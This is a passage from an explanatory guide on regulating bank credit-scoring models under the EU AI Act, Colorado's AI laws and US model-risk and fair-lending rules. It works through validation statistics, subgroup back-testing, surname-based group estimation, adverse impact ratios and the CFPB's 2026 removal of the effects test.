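A finding of no contradictions means that a bank can obey both sets of rules at once, but obeying one may not count towards the other. For example, the bank might still have to give the same information to two authorities on separate forms. In a resolution four days after the EBA published its results, the European Parliament called existing financial legislation "mainly sufficient" for AI as firms then used it, but warned that unclear overlaps could raise compliance costs and slow adoption.

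The EBA compared legal texts, so its results don't show how banks comply in practice. Two banks can both satisfy a broad governance rule, one with a detailed policy for every model and the other with three pages on who signs what. The first may need an afternoon to close the gap to the AI Act and the second a year. The grades also can't be added up to measure the work required, because they give a minor filing rule the same weight as human oversight. The EBA planned further work for 2026 and 2027 on a common approach among financial supervisors and AI Act authorities, which should begin to show the differences between banks and between supervisors.

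### Colorado's attempt to exempt banks

Colorado's first AI statute, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, went much further than the EU in accepting existing supervision. According to the law firm Cooley, banks, credit unions and their affiliates could claim full compliance if a state or federal prudential regulator examined them under guidance "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the statute. This deemed compliance was in effect an exemption, because a bank that qualified owed nothing more under the statute.

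Cooley calls the exemption "murky", and the difficulty is the word "equivalent". The federal model guidance covered whether a model was sound, while the Colorado statute covered whether an AI system discriminated. A bank could have argued that model guidance and fair-lending examinations together were equivalent, and the attorney general could have disagreed. Such an exemption also depends on rules the state does not control. Federal regulators have since cut back their rules on both models and fair lending, so a bank that qualified in 2024 might not have qualified in 2026.

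No bank had used the exemption before it was removed, so its removal is not evidence that it would have failed in practice. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, legislators could not agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. A working group proposed a new framework in March 2026. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, appeared on 1 May and passed on 9 May.

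The exemption was removed because it contradicted the rest of the 2024 law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's account, points out that the law singled out lending and health care decisions as important and then exempted many of the organisations that make them. The 2026 act resolved the contradiction by bringing banks in and reducing everyone's duties. The new duties clearly apply to banks, whereas the old ones might not have. Cooley expects the burden on financial institutions to be substantially lighter than under the old law, even without the exemption.

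In place of the exemption, lenders got a clause on notices. Under the act, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, the notice that federal law requires after a refusal counts toward Colorado's notice requirements only if it "also satisfies" them. Cooley's summary leaves out this condition, saying that a lender that sends the federal notice complies with Colorado's notice requirements for the same decision. The lender can send a single letter, but it must include everything Colorado requires. It can add a short statement that an automated system influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and using the consumer's rights. The attorney general's rules would need to specify whether that statement is enough by itself or only points to a fuller one.

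The clause also covers only notices, so customers keep their rights to correction and human review, and the bank must still keep its records. A refusal letter cannot replace the notice that Colorado requires before the decision, because the letter arrives too late and successful applicants never get one. The bank can meet that requirement with a prominent public notice where people apply, such as a link on the application page.

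The 2026 act treats insurers much more favorably. It deems them compliant if they are subject to Colorado's insurance-algorithm statute, without saying that they must obey it. On that wording, an insurer that broke the insurance statute would answer to the insurance commissioner but still count as compliant with the AI law. The act also lets the commissioner write new rules on what insurers must tell consumers, so policyholders may get notices that way. The AI law still covers insurers' hiring tools.

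Compliance with existing law can count under the 2026 act, but compliance with the act is no defence to a breach of any other law. A bank therefore cannot defend a discrimination claim by showing that it sent the required notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) presents the clauses for creditors and insurers as protections that the old law lacked or left underdeveloped. That is fair for insurers, but banks had a broad exemption of uncertain scope under the old law and now have a narrow one whose limits are set out in the text.

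### Mapping the loan model

In Colorado, then, the bank has to amend one letter, post one notice, and arrange for corrections, reviews and records. The European side takes longer. The table lists the AI Act's main duties for the loan model, the existing document that covers most of each one, and what remains to be done.

| AI Act duty | Existing document | Gap left to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Governance and model policies | Comparison with the harmonised standards |
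| Risk management | Model risk assessment | Harm to applicants as well as losses to the bank |
| Technical documentation | Model development file | Any missing items on the Act's list; ten-year retention |
| Provider monitoring | Quarterly performance report | Written monitoring plan; proof of equivalent protection |
| Deployer monitoring | The same report | Named person who can suspend the model and alert authorities |
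| Logs | Loan application records | Automatic record of each use of the model |
| Incident reports | DORA incident procedure | Trigger for breaches of fundamental rights |
| Explanation | Consumer credit explanation | Loans outside the Consumer Credit Directive, such as mortgages |
| Data governance | Data quality report | Check that the data represent the people scored |
| Human oversight | Loan approval rules | Training and authority to overrule the score |
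| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Validation report; DORA security tests | Attacks aimed at the model or its training data |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment, in part | Effects beyond privacy |
| Conformity assessment and registration | None | All of it |

Existing documents partly cover every row except the last, which they don't cover at all. The bank can write most of the additions into documents it already has, and a few, such as naming the person who can suspend the model, need only a single line in a policy.

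A mapping like this goes wrong when someone fills it in by matching titles. In the data governance row, for example, both sets of rules use the word "representative". The EU's capital rules require the data behind a bank's internal capital model to be representative of its actual borrowers. The AI Act requires the data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, as the law firm CMS notes, to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For a scoring model, those people are the applicants.

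Borrowers and applicants are different populations. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank in a year, 1,000 of them under 25, and the bank lends to 8,000, including 500 of the under-25s. Young people make up 10% of applicants and 6.25% of borrowers. If 6.25% of the records in the training data belong to under-25s, the data matches the borrowers, and an analyst could copy the representativeness test from the capital model's file into the AI Act file without noticing a problem. But the data contains over a third fewer young people than it would if it matched the applicants. It also has no repayment records for the 500 young people the bank refused, who may differ from the 500 it accepted.

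The analyst would have caught this by writing down, for each pair of duties, whom each rule protects and whom its test counts. The capital rule protects the bank's solvency, so its test only needs to count borrowers. Article 10 protects people the system might treat wrongly, including some who never became customers. To close the gap, the bank could buy credit bureau records showing how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, and add them to the file before training the next version of the model.

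## Validating and monitoring the model

Once the bank has retrained its loan model on the fuller data, it needs to validate the model again. Banks already validate credit models under banking rules, and the AI Act's testing duties are similar. A compliance team can therefore reuse most of the calculations in the existing validation report. But the report doesn't fully cover the AI Act, which, as in risk management, is concerned with harm to applicants rather than the bank's losses.

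### The steps of a validation

Validators begin with the model's design, which supervisors call its conceptual soundness. They ask why the developers chose these data, inputs and definition of default. In a logistic regression, they can check whether each weight makes sense. In a gradient-boosted model, they change one input at a time and watch the prediction. Suppose the predicted risk rises with each missed payment up to three, then drops at four. A fourth missed payment shouldn't make a borrower safer, so the trees probably fitted a chance pattern in a small group, such as thirty borrowers who had missed four payments and mostly repaid. The developers can add a constraint that stops predicted risk from falling as missed payments rise, and retrain the model.

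The next test uses loans the model has never seen. Suppose the bank trains on loans made from 2021 to 2023, holding back a random fifth of them and every loan made in 2024. The model reaches an AUC of 0.86 on the loans it was trained on, 0.81 on the held-back fifth and 0.77 on the 2024 loans. The fall to 0.81 comes from overfitting, because the trees fitted quirks of particular borrowers. The further fall to 0.77 comes from changes over time in prices, jobs and the bank's customers. A random sample from the same years can't reveal those changes, so validators want data from a later period too. If a plain logistic regression reaches 0.76 on the 2024 loans, the complex model has lost nearly all its advantage. The test is slow, because the bank can't know until December 2025 whether a loan made in December 2024 defaults within a year.

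Validators then compare predicted default rates with actual ones, a step known as outcomes analysis or back-testing. They sort the loans into bands by score. In a band of n loans with a predicted default rate of p, they expect n × p defaults, with a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)). For 2,000 loans at 4%, that gives 80 defaults and a standard deviation of about 9. If the prediction is correct, the count will fall within two standard deviations about 95% of the time, so 90 defaults would be within the expected range, but 110 would need explaining. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession, so the realistic range is wider.

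Somebody also needs the power to stop a bad model. American supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A validator may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing if their manager's bonus depends on the launch date.

The bank won't have its first full set of defaults until a year after launch, so early on it monitors the applicants instead. A common measure, the population stability index, compares today's spread of scores with the spread when the model was built. It is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all score bands, where a is the band's share of applicants now and e is its share when the model was built. Suppose the low, medium and high-risk bands used to hold 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is 0.022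 + 0 + 0.041, or about 0.06, which counts as stable by the usual rule of thumb (under 0.1), even though a bank that refuses everyone in the high-risk band would now refuse 30% of applicants instead of 20%.

### The American guidance of April 2026

For fifteen years, American banks got these steps from the 2011 guidance of the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with joint guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The steps are almost the same, and the agencies mainly changed which banks the guidance is for and what happens to a bank that ignores it.

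The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, including the example bank, which has $50 billion. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are unusually numerous and complex, or whose business goes beyond ordinary community banking. An online lender with $8 billion in assets that uses machine learning to score every applicant might qualify, but the agencies give no numerical test for smaller banks.

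The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the agencies consider both novel and fast-changing. The bank's gradient-boosted score is neither, so the guidance applies to it. If the bank also used a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements for loan officers, it would have to choose that tool's controls under its own risk management. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves.

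The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In its letter to the banks it supervises, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC wrote that non-compliance "alone" will not do so. The word "alone" matters because, in a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies keep the power to act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies may be cautious because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in 2019 that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had issued it as guidance.

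Examiners may have only narrow grounds left for action. In August the agencies adopted a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, listed in the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) as a rule "to Prioritize Material Financial Risks". An examiner who finds a careless validation will probably have to connect it to a broken law or serious losses. Validators also lose some leverage inside the bank, because they can no longer warn a reluctant manager that examiners will object to a skipped test.

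SR 11-7 told banks to review every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 leaves the timing to the bank. One reason for the lighter approach is that yearly reviews of stable, minor models take up experts whom riskier models need. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, gave another reason in written testimony to Congress on 4 June, saying that the agencies had revised the guidance to avoid impeding banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026).

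When the OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), it also cancelled its examiners' handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin, "Credit Scoring Models: Examination Guidance". Of the withdrawn documents, only the 1997 bulletin was written specifically for credit scores, and its appendix covered both safety and soundness and legal compliance. SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring, so an examiner reviewing a bank's loan model now has to find the standards for soundness and for fair lending in separate places.

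Under Regulation B, an older rule that still applies, a lender may use age as a predictive factor only in a statistically sound scoring system that it revalidates periodically. A lender that leaves age out of its score does not need to meet this condition.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June Gould still described it as a plan. A joint request would normally appear in both the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) and its news releases, but neither included one as of 2 December for the bulletins and 4 December for the news releases.

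On 4 November the OCC instead gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence and follows an executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) refers examiners back to the April guidance for models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework changes little for the bank's score. It is also advice to examiners rather than a set of duties, and it creates no new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

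Bank examiners now raise AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a June Reuters report. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have gone further. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

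### The European rules already in force

In the EU, the strictest validation rules apply to capital models, which a bank may use only with its supervisor's permission under the Capital Requirements Regulation. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) explains how it applies those rules. The current edition, published in June 2026, differs from the July 2025 edition only in removing material on estimating how much of an unused credit line customers will draw, so the guide's expectations for machine learning are older than SR 26-2.

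The ECB expects a bank to validate every capital model before first use and once a year after that. Large, complex banks should put developers and validators in separate units under different senior managers, while small entities may use separate staff within one unit. The American agencies are less strict about this separation, writing in SR 26-2 that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and not on how the bank is organised.

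The ECB sets additional requirements for machine learning models that don't apply to logistic regression. A bank must justify using a complicated model by showing that it improves performance or the quality of decisions. In the example, an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.76 for logistic regression, would be a weak argument. Validators must also test how much the results depend on chance and on settings such as the number of trees. For instance, they can retrain the model with a different random seed and count how many borrowers change risk grade.

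The bank must be able to show how much each input contributes to the model's predictions overall, and how much the main inputs contribute to each individual prediction. Validators have to review the explanation tools at least once a year, because the tools can be wrong. If loan officers overrule the model unusually often, the ECB treats that as a strong reason to question its design.

These expectations govern the bank's capital model and affect the loan model only indirectly. The ECB expects banks to manage the risks of all the models they use, and the use test links the two models. If the bank built its loan model by adapting the capital model, the ECB would also want the bank to watch for new risks. It gives the example of added variables that might carry discriminatory information, but describes the result as added risk "for the institution".

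For the loan model, the closest existing text is the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, which apply to automated models that assess creditworthiness, whatever the method. A bank must understand the model's assumptions and limits, keep its inputs and outputs traceable, back-test it regularly, and have procedures for overruling it. It must also have policies for "detecting and preventing bias". Supervisors must either apply the guidelines or explain why they don't, so a bank that ignores them can expect questions from its supervisor. But the EBA did not specify which groups of borrowers to check or how large a gap between groups is too large. A validator could take "bias" in its statistical sense, meaning that predictions are too high or too low on average.

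### What the AI Act adds

Much of the testing the AI Act requires repeats the validation banks already do. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the bank's back-tests already produce the figures. The Act sets no minimum, so a regulator cannot reject a loan model simply because its AUC is 0.77. The provider must state the accuracy level and how it was measured in the instructions for use. Article 15 also requires robustness against errors. For example, if the credit bureau's feed fails and returns blanks, the model must not treat a blank as "no missed payments".

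Article 9, on risk management, requires the bank to test the model against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so that it cannot look at the results and then decide what counts as a pass. Good validators already set thresholds in advance, and a bank can simply record the date it set each one. The bank must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a branch using loan scores to choose which customers to call about overdue bills.

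Besides requiring representative data, Article 10 requires the provider to check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must also suit the place where the bank uses the system. This is a problem for the example bank, which scores applicants in Colorado and Europe with the same model. If 70% of its training records come from Colorado, the model may have learned patterns that depend on American credit cards and medical bills. A single back-test across both markets could hide this, so the bank should at least test each market separately.

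Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the bank to use its monitoring data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems after launch. Repeating last year's AUC test is therefore not enough. The quarterly report also has to cover the data, the risks to applicants and the declared level of accuracy.

The AI Act's sign-off requirements are weaker than those in the existing rules. Under Article 43, a provider of a credit model carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and registers the system, without needing approval from an outside body. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission proposed in 2021 that supervisors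 assess banks' credit models as part of their regular reviews, but legislators dropped the idea.

The capital model needs a supervisor's permission before use, although the Act does not treat it as high-risk. The loan model is high-risk but does not need that permission. Article 43 does not require the person who carries out the loan model's conformity assessment to be independent of the developers. The bank's validators are independent, so they would be a good choice to carry it out.

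### When the portfolio test passes

Suppose the bank approves 10,000 loans, and the model predicts an average default rate of 5.0%. A year later 500 borrowers, or 5.0%, have defaulted, so the model passes the back-test. An analyst then splits the loans into group A and group B and finds that the model predicted 5.0% for each.

| | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate | Range expected from chance |
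|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 450 | 468 | 5.2% | 410 to 490 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 50 | 32 | 3.2% | 37 to 63 |
| All loans | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 5.0% | 458 to 542 |

The model overstates group B's risk by about 56% (5.0 / 3.2 ≈ 1.56). Group A is nine times as large, so understating its risk by a fraction of a percentage point is enough to offset this in the total. A gap as large as group B's would occur by chance only about once in a hundred years of lending.

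The error affects who gets a loan. If the model overstates the risk of group B's applicants in the same proportion, someone with a true default risk of 7% gets a score of 10.9% and misses the bank's 10% cut-off. At the earlier figures of 60 euros earned on a repaid loan and 540 lost on a default, the bank could expect to earn 18 euros from lending to that person. In effect, the cut-off for group B is a true risk of 6.4%.

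SR 26-2 would not require anyone at the bank to split the loans this way. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which is narrower than the "adverse consequences" they wrote in 2011. If the bank wrongly refuses 100 people like the applicant above, it gives up about 1,800 euros a year, which no bank with $50 billion in assets would call material. A thorough validator might still choose to test the model by customer segment, because errors that cancel out this year may not do so next year.

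The EU's capital rules are more precise, requiring a bank to compare predicted and actual default rates for each risk grade and to investigate large deviations. But each grade mixes borrowers from both groups, so the errors can cancel out within a grade as they do in the total. The rules also require banks to add a margin for estimation error, because an estimate that is too low leaves the bank short of capital. Overstating group B's risk does not cause such a shortfall.

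Under the EBA's loan origination guidelines, the bank or its supervisor could catch the error if they take "bias" to include differences between groups. If they take it to mean only the average error, the measured bias is zero and the model passes.

The clearest duty comes from the AI Act's list of what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must record the system's accuracy overall and for the specific groups of people on whom it intends to use the system. To do this, the bank has to produce something like the table above. Article 72 then requires it to keep the figures under review, and Article 9 requires it to judge whether the remaining risk to group B is acceptable. The documentation duty also covers groups that discrimination law doesn't protect, so group B could be seasonal workers or people with short credit histories.

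The duty still has weak points. The Act does not specify which groups to check or how large a gap is too large, and the bank is the first to judge its own model. The bank must also know who belongs to group B, which is difficult for traits that lenders do not record, such as ethnic origin. A model already in use when the duty starts in December 2027 can also be exempt until its design changes significantly.

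Colorado's new law wouldn't reveal the error. A refused applicant from group B can ask the bank to correct wrong data, but here the error is in how the model uses correct data. A human reviewer might approve that applicant without noticing the pattern. The usual discrimination test might also miss it, because it compares approval rates, and two groups can have similar approval rates while the model overstates the risk of one of them.

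Checking more groups also has statistical limits. If group B had only 200 loans, the model would predict 10 defaults, and a true rate of 3.2% would produce about 6. A difference of 4 could easily be chance, so one year's back-test would miss the same error. Combining several years of data helps if the model has not changed much in between. Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. If the bank tests twenty groups and the model is right about all of them, one will probably look wrong by chance. The validators should therefore choose the groups before they see the results, and test a suspicious group again on the next year's loans before anyone rebuilds the model.

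## Testing lending models for discrimination

A model can be accurate on average and still approve far fewer people from one group than from another. American lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), covered such cases under an "effects test". Under the old wording, which the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces, a practice that disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group could be unlawful, whatever the lender intended, unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means.

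Lenders turned that sentence into a sequence of steps. They still have reason to follow it, because other laws use much the same test.

### Estimating who belongs to which group

To compare groups, a lender has to know or estimate which applicants belong to each one. American mortgage lenders must ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex, but Regulation B forbids lenders from asking for most other consumer loans. The example bank knows its Colorado applicants' ages but has to estimate their race, ethnicity and sex.

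For race and ethnicity, the usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts from census figures on how many people with the applicant's surname belong to each group, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. With a protected group G and a comparison group C, the formula is:

P(G | surname, area) = P(G | surname) × P(area | G) / [P(G | surname) × P(area | G) + P(C | surname) × P(area | C)]

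P(area | G) is the share of G's members who live in the applicant's area. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to G and 30% to C, and that one in 10,000 members of G and four in 10,000 members of C live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant belongs to G is 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4), or about 37%. The lender then counts the application as 0.37 of an application from G and 0.63 of one from C, and adds up each group's fractions across all applicants.

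### Comparing approval rates

The adverse impact ratio compares the two approval rates:

adverse impact ratio = (approved in protected group / applicants in protected group) / (approved in comparison group / applicants in comparison group)

The bank's current model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in the comparison group and 420 of 1,000 in the protected group, so the ratio of approval rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Many lenders treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. The 0.80 figure comes from 1978 federal hiring guidelines, and no lending statute sets a threshold.

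A lender also has to rule out chance. Here the gap of 18 percentage points is about eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 20 applicants in each group, approvals of 12 and 8 would give a similar ratio but could easily be due to chance. The ratio also makes lenders with high approval rates look better. A lender that approves 95% of the comparison group and 90% of the protected group scores 0.95, although it refuses the protected group twice as often.

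Estimating applicants' group membership can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose the true rates are 42% for the protected group and 60% for the comparison group, and the surname method gives applicants an average weight of 0.8 in their own group and 0.2 in the other. The estimated approval rate is then 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 60% = 45.6% for the protected group and 56.4% for the comparison group. The estimated ratio is 0.81 instead of the true 0.70, so a lender with a pass mark of 0.80 would not investigate further. Errors can also exaggerate a gap, for instance if the method is most certain about members of the protected group who live in poor areas.

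An accurate model can still produce a low ratio. If members of the protected group have lower incomes and default more often, the model will approve fewer of them. The effects test therefore also covers why the lender uses the model and whether it could use something else.

### The business reason

Under the old commentary on Regulation B, a minimum income requirement for an overdraft, for example, could exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if the lender could show that income at that level was related to creditworthiness. Nearly every input to a statistical model passes this test, because developers keep only inputs that help predict default. The harder cases involve inputs that describe the people around an applicant.

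The Massachusetts attorney general's case against Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, concerned its underwriting model's use of the cohort default rate, which is the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could get different scores because they had attended different colleges. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to set up fair-lending tests and controls for its models. The settlement did not resolve whether using the rate was justified or how large a gap between groups the law allows.

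### Searching for an alternative

If the business reason is valid, the lender looks for another model that would serve it about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Developers can remove or replace inputs, change settings such as tree depth, or penalize unequal approval rates during training. Many models can reach almost the same accuracy, and their gaps often differ. The developers discard any model if another is more accurate and has a smaller gap, then choose among the rest.

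Suppose the search at the bank produces this candidate:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in comparison group (of 1,000) | 600 | 580 |
| Approved in protected group (of 1,000) | 420 | 464 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.745 |

The bank has to calculate the cost of the change from approvals and defaults, because the fall in AUC does not measure it. The alternative approves 24 more people, who would bring in 1,440 euros if they all repaid, at the earlier figure of 60 euros per repaid loan. Each additional default reduces that by 600 euros, the 60 not earned plus the 540 lost. The alternative is therefore more profitable only if it adds no more than two defaults. With 41 defaults under the current model and 44 under the alternative, profit falls from 36,600 to 36,240 euros, or about 1%.

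The bank may not be able to measure a difference this small. In a validation file of 10,000 loans with 500 defaults, the standard error of an AUC of 0.75 is about 0.013, more than twice the gap between the two models. Scoring the same loans with both models makes the comparison more precise, but perhaps not enough. The ratio is uncertain too. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a measured ratio of 0.80 is consistent with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.87.

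A search can also find a model that looks less discriminatory partly by chance. If developers try 300 models on one set of data and keep the one with the best ratio, part of the improvement will disappear with new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argued that formal definitions of a less discriminatory model have problems without data held back from the search. They concluded that the law cannot rely on numbers alone and needs a standard of reasonableness. They also found mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a lender can search, but showed that these limits are weak, so they are a poor reason not to search at all.

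### How much accuracy to give up, and who decides

Under the old wording, the alternative had to serve the lender's need "as well". On a strict reading, any measurable loss of accuracy rules out an alternative. On a looser reading, a loss too small to distinguish from chance does not count, and the bank in the example would probably have to switch.

In 2020, the online lending platform Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to have the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm identified an alternative model with a smaller gap for Black applicants, but the review ended in 2024 without agreement on whether the alternative was accurate enough. Because the review was voluntary, the firm could not make Upstart adopt the alternative.

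In practice the lender decides first, and an examiner or court reviews the decision only if somebody raises it. Lenders also have a reason not to test for discrimination. Regulation B lets a lender keep certain self-tests confidential, but that protection doesn't cover statistical analysis of its existing loan files, so a memo that records a ratio of 0.70 can become evidence against a bank that did nothing about it.

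*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested lending models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and economic position, although it did not use sensitive traits. Its approval rate for creditworthy members of that group was 16.5 percentage points lower than for other creditworthy applicants. A neural network, a more flexible type of model, was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but widened the gap between groups, lowering the adverse impact ratio to 0.58.

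Alcarva then tried several corrections. Reweighing gives some training records more influence so that group membership and repayment are no longer linked in the data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. It produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. This second corrected model was more accurate and fairer than the plain logistic regression, which weakens the case for treating a simple, readable model as the safe choice.

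The study covers one lender, and it defines the group by both ethnicity and economic position, so some of the gap may reflect low income. Both corrections also require data on each person's group membership during training. The finished model does not use this data to score applicants, but American lawyers disagree about whether training a model this way is itself discrimination.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

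The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The new text states that ECOA does not provide for the test. The agency also deleted a comment warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the test. Lenders remain liable if they deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected trait. For example, a bank still breaks the law if it adds postcodes to its model to keep out an ethnic group, but on the CFPB's reading it does not if it adds them to predict default and they exclude the same people.

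CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases its legal argument on the statute's wording. When the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, it treated the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to the effects of an action, as central. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B, had relied on congressional committee reports instead. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, though one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds. Two more assumed that such claims were allowed without deciding the question. In the CFPB's view, none of these courts analysed the statute's text closely.

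Opponents replied that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that created the doctrine, and that Congress wrote ECOA with *Griggs* in mind. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The 2015 case also supported the opponents, because the Court applied disparate impact to a second section of the Fair Housing Act that has no effects wording. The CFPB answered that an exemption for property appraisers in that section would be pointless unless the section covered disparate impact, and that ECOA has no similar provision. The agency's argument is strongest if a court considers only the text, but the committee reports matter much more if the court finds the text ambiguous.

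The two sides also disagree about how the test affects lenders. The CFPB fears that lenders will try to avoid liability by considering race or sex when they design their policies, and that this raises constitutional problems. It added that liability may burden AI developers and hold back models that could widen access to credit. Some opponents replied that the number of loans is not fixed, so helping one group need not hurt another. The bank's alternative doesn't fit either account neatly, because it approves 24 more people in total but 20 fewer from the comparison group. The bank could avoid that reduction by lending to more people, if it accepted the extra defaults.

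The opponents' main practical argument is that intent is hard to prove, especially with automated models. The bank's ratio of 0.70 came from hundreds of small trees fitted to past loans. Nobody chose it, so a plaintiff who had to prove intent would be unable to show that anyone intended it.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the change. Some lenders that supported it asked the agency to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' group membership to check their own lending. The agency declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has neither the authority nor the expertise to advise on other laws.

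### Laws that still reach disparate impact

Those other laws matter because the CFPB changed only its own regulation. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation under that act, but the repeal would not overturn the 2015 Supreme Court decision. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the CFPB's rule, reports that every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute. Some states apply these statutes to disparate impact through regulations or court decisions, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may also cover it.

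Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders about the same remaining liability and notes that the OCC has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair-lending examinations. Federal examiners are therefore unlikely to ask about the ratio for an ordinary personal loan, and the pressure to measure it comes from states and private plaintiffs.

Applicants can still sue under ECOA and ask a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. A lender has a strong defense for now, because ECOA protects anyone who follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. The protection would not cover loans the lender refuses after such a ruling.

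### Two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued on 27 May 2026 in the federal court in Washington, DC. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients that include lenders, and SolasAI develops software. Both companies have experience of testing and a commercial interest in it.

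The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB exceeded its powers, and that it handled the process badly. They say the cost-benefit analysis was flawed and object to a 32-day comment period that included a holiday. The plaintiffs also call the rule "independently invalid" because of how the agency's acting director was appointed (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). In the rule, the CFPB says that it had to bring the regulation into line with the statute, and that the number and depth of the comments showed that people had enough time.

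The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it remains in force. Both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

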